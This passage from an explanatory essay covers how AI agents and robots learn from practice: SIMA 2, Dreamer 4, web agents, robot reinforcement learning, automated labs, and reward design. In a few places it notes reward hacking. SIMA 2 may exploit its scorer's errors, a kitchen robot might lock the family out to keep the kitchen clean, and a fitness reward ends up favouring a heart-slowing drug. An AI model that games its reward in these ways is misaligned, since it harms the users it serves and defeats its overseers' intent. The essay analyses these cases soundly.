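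The most direct test would be to compare a base model with its trained version, as in the dispute over RLVR, but on problems nobody has solved. If the base model also found the proof, human text and a long search would have been enough. OpenAI has released neither the model behind the manuscripts nor the prompts, so nobody outside the company can run this test. Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem from a single prompt as unverified until others can repeat them.

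Several mathematicians suspect that the model sets some of its own problems. They told *Scientific American* that some of the questions in the manuscripts were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If they are right, the model is much more like Absolute Zero than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

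The test could also fail to separate the contributions of the two kinds of training. Suppose a model trained only on human text and a model trained only by trial and error each solve none of ten open problems, while a model trained both ways solves four. Both kinds of training were necessary for all four solutions, so it makes no sense to credit two to each. The Riemann proof may well be like this. DiscoRL's learning rule is a far smaller achievement, but its agents were not trained on any human mathematics, so it is much easier to tell what came from their own experience.

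## What do agents gain from practice in virtual worlds?

DiscoRL's agents learned by playing video games, while most of the language models described so far practised by answering questions. Each of those tasks ended when the model gave its answer. In a virtual world, such as a game, a simulated house or a copy of a shopping website, each action changes the situation and the agent has to act again.

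Collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft shows the difference. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated landscape, gathers materials, makes progressively better tools, and digs for the diamond. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 a second. The player sees only what is in front of them and has to remember the rest. Finding the diamond doesn't show which actions helped. Mistakes also have lasting effects, since a player who drops a pickaxe into lava has to make another.

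An agent that has only imitated experts copes badly with its own mistakes. If it copies the expert correctly in 99.9% of its actions, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a mistake. A mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover. Practice gives the agent experience of those situations.

### How SIMA 2 learned to play

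SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays commercial 3D video games. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. The SIMA Team (2025) built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the test tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Training on text and images about games evidently doesn't teach a model to play them.

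Most of SIMA 2's gameplay data came from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, while others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The researchers first trained the model to imitate these recordings, along with examples of reasoning and dialogue that Gemini had added. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success. Contractors suggested most of these tasks, and the researchers dropped any that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed.

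In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The people knew the games well, but some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and people did better without the limits. So SIMA 2 came close to experienced players on short tasks.

Learning to play also weakened some of the model's other abilities. It scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model in coding, 15.4% lower in competition mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but a fifth of the science score seems a large loss for an agent that is supposed to draw on Gemini's general knowledge.

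The researchers also tested SIMA 2 on two games excluded from its training. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, so ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, is the better test. SIMA 2 outperformed the first SIMA in ASKA by more than 10 percentage points. On their first attempts, people who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. But they learned the basics within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners.

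### Gemini as task-setter and scorer

To improve further in ASKA, SIMA 2 practised without new human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed a task that looked achievable from the current position, and SIMA 2 attempted it. Another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The researchers trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeated the process. The task-setting model had access to the scores, so it could set more practice on skills that scored low.

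The SIMA Team also ran this process on a fixed set of tasks to measure the improvement separately from the choice of tasks. SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them at the start and on all of them by the end. Its average score overtook that of people with at least several hours of practice in the game. However, the same Gemini model supplied both the reward and these scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to exploit that model's errors, as happens with learned rewards in RLHF.

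In a second test, which depends less on Gemini's scores, the researchers gave SIMA 2 instructions by hand to see how far it could progress through the game. After practising, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. It had also learned to use ASKA's unusual crafting menu, which it had struggled with at first. That makes it fairly likely that some of the skills were new to the model, although a comparison over many attempts would be stronger evidence.

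The tasks Gemini proposes and what it can recognise in a video limit how much the agent can improve. Gemini plays very badly, but this doesn't limit the agent, because Gemini can still recognise a good attempt, just as a person who can't do a backflip can judge one.

Scoring errors matter most on hard tasks, where the agent has most to learn. If SIMA 2 succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, a scorer that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures will accept nine of each, so half of the accepted attempts are bad examples. If SIMA 2 succeeds in 90 attempts, the same scorer will accept 81 successes and one failure.

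These scores are closer to a grounded reward than most ratings of a chatbot's answers, because Gemini is shown the results of the actions. But the scoring rules also penalise unnecessary actions, so a strange detour that works better than the usual route could lose points. The researchers adjusted these rules to match people's choices between pairs of videos. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes the improvement as happening "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". That fairly describes the practice in ASKA, but people had already taught SIMA 2 to play and shaped its reward.

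### From XLand to Genie 3

An agent that practises in one game will eventually run out of things to learn there. DeepMind's XLand project addressed this in 2021 with a program that combined landscapes, objects and goals into an enormous number of small 3D games. The program picked games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents at each stage of training. The agents learned by reinforcement learning without human demonstrations and could make progress in many games they had never played. But all the games used the same basic parts, designed by people.

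Genie 3, a newer DeepMind system, is a world model that generates a scene from a text description or a picture and updates it as the agent moves, which greatly widens the range of possible worlds. The SIMA Team let SIMA 2 practise in generated cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in generated natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks. So practice in one kind of scenery helped in another, at least by Gemini's scoring. But the tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, which takes much the same skill in both settings.

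### Practice inside a learned world model

According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, which are too few controls for a game like Minecraft. The paper's agent, Dreamer 4, learned inside a world model of Minecraft that responds to the full mouse and keyboard.

Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players. The network learned to predict the next frame of a video from the earlier frames and the player's actions. They then trained it to imitate the players' actions and to predict when they would complete a task. The agent then practised entirely inside the model. It started from a recorded moment and chose an action, the model generated the next frame, and another part of the network estimated the reward. Reinforcement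 learning used these estimates to improve the agent's choices. The agent played the real game only when the researchers tested it.

In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent that only imitated the players, but started from a model with much more general knowledge, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and found no diamonds. People are still much better than Dreamer 4 and need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. But practice inside its world model made Dreamer 4 faster and more reliable than the version that had only imitated the recordings.

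People also had to divide the task into smaller ones. Dreamer 4 discounts later rewards with γ = 0.997 per action, so a reward one minute away counts for about 3% of its full value, and a diamond 24,000 actions away counts for almost nothing. Hafner and colleagues therefore used 20 shorter tasks, each with its own reward, and gave the agent a fixed order of tasks leading to the diamond.

Practice in a world model is useful only if the model is accurate enough. A person playing inside Dreamer 4's model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so a player who looks away for longer may turn back to a different landscape. Inventory items also sometimes change for no reason. An agent could learn habits that work only because of such errors.

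Strictly speaking, Dreamer 4's practice produced synthetic data rather than experience, because Minecraft itself never responded to the agent's actions. If nobody in the recordings had put sand in a furnace, any prediction by the model that it turns into glass would be a guess. The agent can learn from such practice only how to make better use of what the recordings already show.

Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, learned by playing the game itself. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Dreamer 3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, without any human data. The comparison with Dreamer 4 isn't exact, because Dreamer 3 had simpler controls, with single commands for making tools. Still, the result shows that an agent can find a diamond without human recordings if it can keep failing for long enough. Dreamer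 4's approach is more useful where failure is slow or dangerous, as with robots.

### Learning from websites that give no reward

Many computer tasks give the agent no reliable reward. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was correct. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained agents on what happened after their actions, without scoring the results.

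Their method starts from expert demonstrations. At each step, the agent also tries several actions of its own and records the results. While booking a flight, for example, it might enter an invalid date and get an error message. Zhang and colleagues used these results in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the language model learns to predict the new situation s′ from the old situation s and the action a. Training reduces

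loss = −Σ ln p(s′ | s, a)

As with a reward model, the loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to what happened. Once the model has learned what its actions do, it learns to imitate the expert as usual. In self-reflection, the model instead compares the results of its own action and the expert's, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on that explanation and the expert's action.

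Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments, with three models of 3 to 8 billion weights. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, predicting results raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. On travel planning, self-reflection raised the largest model's rate from 17.2% to 32.2%. More realistic websites remained very hard, and the largest model succeeded only 8.5% of the time on them, up from 4.9%. In WebShop, training with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitating all of them.

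In three environments that do give a reward, Zhang and colleagues followed this training with reinforcement learning. The resulting models performed better than those that had started from plain imitation, and models that began with reinforcement learning performed worst. In these tests, human or other expert demonstrations were a useful first step.

Self-reflection is inherently limited, though, because it assumes the expert is right. If the agent finds a shortcut that the expert missed, it still has to explain why the expert's action was better. Zhang and colleagues found a mild version of this problem when the agent tried many alternatives at each step. Some of these alternatives also led to success, which made the comparison with the expert less useful.

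### Does practice in one environment help in another?

The most direct measurements come from Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in all five:

| Practised in | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
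| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items from recipes) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in environments where it practised and three points in others. Some scores fell sharply, however. Practice in BabyAI cut the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Practice carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. When the model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its success on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. The model seems to have learned mostly how a particular environment works, and much less about how to approach an unfamiliar one.

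*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. In early experiments, the model's scores in unseen environments fell as its scores in the training environment rose. The model had already practised in WebShop, and in some experiments had also learned from demonstrations, so it may have had more to forget than the Qwen model.

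Practice on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped agents more in SciWorld than practice in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld looks more like SciWorld. Both involve handling objects in rooms, one in a house and the other in a laboratory. Liu and colleagues think environments are useful when they give the agent a lot of information to sort through and require long plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, but the researchers also tested the effect of extra information directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent sees. This consistently improved the agent's performance in other environments, as did having it reason step by step during training.

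How much practice helps may also depend on what the model has already learned from human text. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, reports strong transfer from practice in mathematics, coding and science, but very little in abstract logic. It attributes the difference to how much of each subject was in the models' pretraining data. If that is right, some of the apparent general skill gained from practice is human knowledge that practice makes easier to use.

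### Can developers simply add more worlds?

Agents that learn mainly about the environments they practise in may benefit from practising in more of them. Xi and colleagues found that training in several environments, mixed together or one after another, gave better overall results than training in one, with little forgetting. But *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), warns that each additional environment tends to help less. It also cites an argument that simple tasks in a complex environment may teach more than complex tasks in a simple one.

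Building the environments is expensive too. A language model can imitate a website's responses cheaply but will sometimes get them wrong. Some developers compromise by letting agents practise on a saved copy of a real database. Programs can also generate tasks, or a model can write whole games, as in SPADE. However, Huang and colleagues find that most methods for adjusting tasks to the agent's level need either answers that a program can check or people to keep the quality high.

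Human knowledge enters these systems at different points:

| System | World | Tasks | Scoring | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | A commercial game | Gemini's suggestions | Gemini, adjusted to people's choices | Many, from other games |
| Dreamer 4 | A model of recorded human play | 20 tasks in a fixed order | A reward model trained on the recordings | 2,541 hours of play |
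| Early Experience | Existing test environments | The designers' tasks | None; the expert's action is the target | Needed in every environment |
| Xi and colleagues' agents | Existing test environments | The designers' tasks | Programs | None in this stage of training |

Demonstrations are the easiest of these to remove, but only if the agent sometimes succeeds without them. Liu and colleagues found that their model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they had to show it expert solutions first. A company such as Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to do without human demonstrations, would have to design early tasks that a beginner can sometimes complete by chance, and that takes a good deal of human knowledge about what makes a task easy.

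## What changes when the experience is physical?

Physical experience, unlike a game or a proof checker, can supply facts that neither the agent nor its designers knew. For example, flattened cardboard boxes tend to stick together and bend when a robot picks one up. A programmer who didn't know this would leave it out of a packing simulator, and an agent trained in that simulator would first discover it in the factory.

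These facts also change over time. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of human-shaped robots, lists worn parts, drifting sensors and unfamiliar objects among the reasons a policy can get worse after the robot goes into service.

### What does a physical trial cost?

Suppose a robot needs five million trials, about as many as the games in AlphaGo Zero's first training run, and each takes 30 seconds:

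5,000,000 × 30 seconds = 150,000,000 seconds ≈ 4.8 years

A hundred robots could finish in about 17 days, but only if they worked day and night with no pause between trials. In practice, someone or something has to put the objects back before each new trial. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a robot that improved at plugging in an Ethernet cable using 15 minutes of data. Collecting that data took two hours, mostly because of resets and other overhead. At that ratio, the hundred robots would need more than four months.

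Some early projects ran many trials on real robots, though nobody seems to have run five million for a single skill. QT-Opt, a Google system from 2018, learned to grasp objects from over 580,000 real attempts, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

Equipment also breaks down. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives an unusually detailed log of 96 robots practising for one working day. They completed 9,834 attempts, most of them at packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. Faults, ranging from a lost network connection to a bad joint or battery, occurred about every 22 minutes. All 96 robots stopped for an hour at noon while their operators had lunch, but the faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time, because the software restarted each affected robot separately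 while the others carried on.

Mistakes are also more dangerous. A Go program can start with random moves and lose thousands of games without harming anyone, but a strong robot arm that moves at random may break its gripper or hit somebody. Nguyen and colleagues argue that physical safety must set hard limits on how a robot may change its own policy. Developers therefore usually begin with a policy that already behaves sensibly, which makes practice safer but makes the robot less likely to find a completely different way to do the job.

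### Can robots practise in simulation instead?

A simulator avoids most of these problems but never matches the real world exactly. If its surfaces have slightly too much friction, for example, the agent may learn a grip that is too weak for real objects. Domain randomisation deals with this by picking new values for properties such as friction, weight and motor delay before each attempt. The agent doesn't see these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range. An agent with memory can also nudge an object, notice how far the object slides and adjust its grip.

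The designers need to know that friction matters, but not how slippery the real object is. If they vary friction between 0.5 and 1.1 and the true value is 0.7, the real world is one more variation of the simulation. But this works only for properties they thought of varying. If nobody knows that boxes stick together, varying friction won't teach the agent to separate them.

The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The agent practised only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, and then controlled a real five-fingered hand. The simulator's physical properties were fixed at first, and the range of each widened as the agent improved. The hand succeeded in 60% of trials with cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% with the hardest scrambles, but there were only ten trials of each. The agent learned only to handle the cube, while an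 ordinary program worked out which faces to turn.

More recent work uses real experience to correct the simulator. In *ASAP* (2025), He, Gao and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation to imitate people's athletic movements, then recorded what happened when the real robot tried them. A second network learned to adjust the actions in the simulator so that the simulated robot moved like the real one. After further practice in the corrected simulator, the real robot followed the movements more closely. This partly answers Javed's objection to simulators, because the correction came from the robot's own data. People still chose which movements to record, and the network could learn only from errors that showed up in them.

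### How π∗0.6 learned from its own attempts

Cloth, liquids and cardboard are hard to simulate accurately, so Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, had its robots practise on the real things. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, mostly by people controlling the robots remotely, and then from further demonstrations of the particular task.

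Then the robots tried the task themselves. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The reward was −1 for every step until success, as in the maze example, with a large extra penalty for failure. A separate network learned to predict the value of each moment, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed.

The researchers used these predictions to calculate an advantage for each action:

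A = (reward over the next N steps) + (value after them) − (value before them)

Suppose a robot folding a shirt is estimated to need another 1,000 steps. One second later, after 50 steps, the estimate is 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original estimate. If it had dropped a sleeve and the new estimate were 1,020, the advantage would be −70. The calculation can therefore identify a good second in an attempt that later failed, or a clumsy second in one that succeeded.

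The policy then trained on all of this data, good and bad. Each action had a short text label, "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its advantage was above or below a threshold for the task. When the robot did the task after training, its instructions included the "positive" label, so it favoured the kind of action that had gone with faster progress. Two other ways of learning from the same data produced much slower robots.

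Operators' corrections always got the positive label, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well. Amin and colleagues don't expect corrections to be enough, because an operator who takes over disrupts the robot's attempt and people can't easily teach small improvements, such as greater speed. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not have tried.

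Practice on the robots more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The model used for comparison had learned the same tasks from demonstrations, so the gain came from the practice and corrections. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Success rates passed 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts.

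Two smaller experiments left out the corrections. In one, four robots folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts. The success rate was above 90% after the first round, and the number folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. In the other, the robots had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, they succeeded 97% of the time. So a robot can correct a specific fault through its own experience if someone labels the results.

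These experiments don't settle whether the skills were new to the model. The earlier policy sometimes succeeded at each of these tasks, so practice may mostly have made the model faster and more reliable, as RLVR often does with language models. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore very little.

### Have later robots done better?

In the Ethernet experiment, the company kept its large model fixed and trained a small network to adjust the large model's proposed movements. The final policy plugged in the cable in a median of 66 time steps, compared with 228 before practice and 146 for people controlling the robot remotely. Half of its attempts were faster than any human demonstration. This is good evidence that the robot became better than people at using those arms. But remote control is awkward, and a person could probably plug in a cable much faster by hand.

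Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single policy for eight tasks on 16 robots, whereas the final versions of π∗0.6 each specialised in one task. The robots practised for four hours and collected about 60 hours of data between them, while operators stepped in when needed. The researchers averaged the scores on the four longest tasks, such as making a cocktail or brewing tea, where each step could earn full, half or no marks:

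| Training | Average score on long tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.68 |
| Also imitating successful attempts | 0.73 |
| Their version of the π∗0.6 method | 0.77 |
| Their own method, using recorded data only | 0.79 |
| Their own method, after four hours of practice | 0.91 |

The recorded data already included successes and failures by earlier policies, so the rise from 0.79 to 0.91 is evidence that fresh experience helps, because it includes the mistakes the robot's current policy makes. The operators' help also contributed to the rise.

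In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators corrected the robots only in an earlier stage. Afterwards, people labelled attempts and reset the scene but gave no more examples of what to do. The policy imitated only its own successful attempts. When a robot failed, a program took up to three seconds of video from just before the end of the attempt, looked for similar moments in successful attempts, and trained the policy on those more often. If a robot jammed a charger into the box at an angle, the policy would train more on cases where another robot had put one in straight.

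After 96 robots practised phone packaging, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Both figures come from tests on two robots that had supplied none of the training data, which matters because even robots of the same model differ slightly. Six people who controlled the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time.

Smaller fleets did worse. With sixteen robots the success rate rose only to 86.7%, and with eight it fell below the starting level. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so these results don't show whether the number of robots mattered or just the amount of data. Without the search for relevant moments, the 16-robot policy's success rate fell to 64.2%, so a robot that simply imitates its own successes can evidently get worse.

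Both groups also tried the π∗0.6 method for comparison. It helped on Wang and colleagues' long tasks but scored 75.0% on phone packaging, slightly below the policy it started from. The difference was five successes in 120 trials, which could be chance, and the researchers gave the method only one round of practice. Neither group tested Physical Intelligence's own model, so these aren't independent checks of its results. Outside tests should become easier, because in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting other developers train and run its latest models on their own robots.

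The company has also used robots' experience to train a more general model. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) combined demonstrations and videos of people with attempts, including failures, by robots that had already practised. The model was trained with labels for how fast and how well each attempt had gone. This training resembles distillation in language models. The company says the model can make espresso and fold laundry about as well as the specialists without extra training for each task.

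None of these experiments shows a robot improving over months of ordinary use. Wang and colleagues' robots practised for four hours, and the log from the 96 robots covers one day. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues found that developers usually freeze a humanoid's policy before putting it into service. When robots do change afterwards, the changes increasingly go into small add-on modules that developers can remove if something goes wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark designed to measure whether a humanoid keeps improving, and no existing system that guarantees an update won't damage a skill the robot needs for safety.

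### Can a laboratory learn from its own experiments?

An AI running an automated laboratory could learn things nobody knows, because it can make a substance that has never existed and measure it, whereas a robot that gets better at folding shirts is learning something people already know how to do.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory seemed to have done this in 2023. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Programs chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and a model trained on published papers suggested recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders and took X-ray measurements, and another program identified the products. If a recipe failed, the system used the results to choose a different one.

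Even by the lab's own account, recipes based on published human work produced 35 of the 41 compounds, and learning from failed experiments added only six.

The larger problem was identifying the products. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had found no new materials. In many cases, the calculations had predicted a compound with two metals in separate, regular positions, but the lab had probably made a known version with the metals mixed at random. The two versions can have very similar X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the lab's project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully, but said the aim was to show what an automated laboratory could do.

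So physical feedback can be unreliable. The X-ray data came from real powders, but the program that interpreted the data could still be wrong, and the lab would then have treated a failure as a success. As with the disputed enzyme discovery, someone also had to check whether the result was already known.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, made a more modest claim that is easier to believe. They had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the model proposed mixtures of ingredients and used the measured results to propose new mixtures. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, the companies reported a cost 40% below the previous best. Measuring how much protein a mixture makes is simpler than identifying an unknown crystal, so the model probably did find a recipe that people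 didn't have. But the companies tested the recipe on only one protein, and people still prepared materials and supervised the work.

### Is physical time a natural brake?

Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experiments take may act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. The obvious reply is that a laboratory can run many experiments at once. How much this helps depends on how long each experiment takes and how many must wait for the results of earlier ones. Roughly,

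total time = R × (nt/m + d)

where R is the number of rounds, n the number of tests in each, t the machine time for one test and m the number of machines. The last term, d, is a delay that extra machines can't shorten, such as the time cells need to grow.

Suppose a laboratory is developing a new paint in ten rounds. In each round, it weathers 1,000 samples together for a week, then tests each one for an hour. With ten testing machines, each round takes 168 hours of weathering and 100 hours of testing, so the project takes about 112 days. With 1,000 machines, it takes about 70 days. Adding even more machines would save almost no time, because the ten rounds still require ten weeks of weathering.

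A simulator that could rule out nine in ten samples beforehand would help about as much, bringing the project to about 74 days with the original ten machines. To bring it well below 70 days, the simulator would have to predict the effects of weathering or make some of the rounds unnecessary. It might do so for a familiar kind of paint, because people have already measured how similar paints age. For an entirely new kind, somebody would first have to leave samples outside to check the simulator's predictions.

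The physical world therefore slows learning most when results take a long time to arrive and each experiment depends on the last, as in Silver and Sutton's example of drug trials. If doctors have to follow patients for two years to detect a side effect, they will still need those two years even if they recruit ten times as many patients.

It is much weaker for robot skills. Four robots would need only about four hours, plus resets, to complete a round of 300 folding attempts, even if each lasted the full 200 seconds allowed. The robots needed so few attempts because they had already learned from a huge number of demonstrations. Developers can also copy what one robot learns to all the others.

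The brake also doesn't apply to improvements that need no new physical experiments. A system that finds a better training algorithm, as DiscoRL did, can test it on existing computers. New chips and power stations still take time to build, so physical limits would eventually slow this kind of progress, but perhaps not when slowing down would make AI safer.

For now, human labeling may limit robot learning more than physics does. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy couldn't learn from an attempt until an operator had marked it as a success or a failure. More robots would only give the operators more attempts to mark.

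## Where does the reward come from when success cannot be checked automatically?

An operator can see at a glance whether a robot has packed a phone properly. It is much harder to tell whether a tutor has taught a child well or whether an assistant's health advice was good, because the results take months to appear and depend on many other things. Reinforcement learning improves whatever the reward measures, so how far it can go beyond games, proofs and code depends on whether developers can find good rewards for tasks like these.

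The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing and open-ended questions as examples of tasks where success cannot be checked automatically. Several answers may be acceptable, and the best one depends on the situation, people's preferences and what happens later. People can rate some answers, but models produce far more than anyone could read.

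### Is any reward enough?

One view is that the choice of reward matters less than it seems. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose that intelligence and all its abilities can arise from maximising a single reward if the environment is rich enough.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to keep a kitchen clean. It has to tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them without breaking them, and remember where they go. It also helps to understand a conversation about tonight's dinner, so that it can predict the next mess, and to persuade the children to make less of it. Nobody has to design a separate goal for vision, memory or language, because cleaning the kitchen well requires all of them. A robot rewarded for collecting round pebbles might likewise eventually have to understand tides or run a company. Silver and colleagues therefore expect many different rewards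 to lead to similar abilities.

Their main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward given only for winning. But they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and a kitchen is far more complex than a Go board. A kitchen robot that starts with random movements might do a lot of damage long before language became useful to it.

Herbert Roitblat objects, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. The objection is partly fair, because Silver and colleagues accept that some reward could be found to describe any behaviour, which would make a weak version of the claim empty. Their claim is stronger: simple rewards produce abilities that nobody chose the reward to produce. This can be tested,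 but so far only in narrow environments.

Even if the hypothesis is true, developers can't use it to choose a reward. A robot rewarded for keeping the kitchen clean could do so by locking the family out. If almost any reward can produce a capable agent, the agent's ability isn't evidence that its reward was a good one. The kitchen example also doesn't specify how the robot's reward is measured, except in a footnote that suggests occasional inspection by a person.

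### Can one number stand for several goals?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the use of a single number. Most real tasks have several goals that conflict, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. Imagine a delivery robot with a choice of three routes:

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

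If w is the weight on speed, the reward is

reward = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety

Route C always gets 4. Route A gets 10w and route B gets 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. So no choice of weights makes the robot take route C, even though it is the only acceptable route for an owner who wants at least 3 points on both.

Using the lower of the two scores as the reward solves this case, because C gets 4 and the others get nothing. So the example counts against weighted sums, but not against single-number rewards in general. Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, such as never giving up any safety for any amount of speed. In general, no single number can represent such a ranking.

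Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a robot walks down two corridors and may keep left or right, as long as it picks the same side in both. For left-left to beat left-right, keeping left in the second corridor must earn more than keeping right, but for right-right to beat right-left, it must earn less. These can't both be true, so the reward must also depend on which side the robot chose in the first corridor. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to tasks with several objectives and tasks where the agent should avoid risk.

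Satinder Singh and Doina Precup worked on both *Reward is enough* and Abel's proof. The two papers are compatible because *Reward is enough* allows the environment, including its reward, to depend on everything that has happened so far. The proof is a warning to people who write rewards, because a goal that is easy to state in words may need a reward that depends on earlier events.

Vamplew and colleagues' most practical argument is that an agent should keep its goals separate while it learns. If its owner later cares more about safety, an agent that has learned the speed and safety of each route can switch at once, while an agent trained only on a single score combining the two has to learn again. Separate goals can also show when the agent faces a trade-off it hasn't learned to make. If a parrot flies into an automated factory, a system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against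 production could stop and call a person. But someone still has to measure safety, even when it is a separate goal.

### A reward that the user helps to choose

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurements, and they outline a way for users to help choose which measurements to use. A neural network acts as the reward function. It takes in what the user has said and data from the environment, and combines the relevant measurements into one number. The user then says how satisfied they are, and the developers use these answers to adjust the network.

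Their example is a user who asks an assistant to "improve my fitness". The reward function might combine resting heart rate, sleep and steps:

reward = w₁ × fall in heart rate + w₂ × extra sleep + w₃ × extra steps

The system learns on two levels. On the lower level, the assistant learns to give advice that maximises this reward. On the upper level, the system adjusts the weights so that the advice satisfies the user. A watch can supply thousands of measurements for each opinion the user gives, so a little human data can guide a lot of learning.

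The numbers below are invented. Heart rate is in beats per minute, sleep in hours a night and steps in thousands a day. All three weights start at 1.

| Advice | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily walks | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Very hard training | 7 | −1 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| A drug that slows the heart | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

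At first, very hard training gets the highest reward. The user tries it, sleeps badly and complains, so the system raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 6. Daily walks now get a higher reward than hard training, as the user wanted, but the drug gets a higher reward than either.

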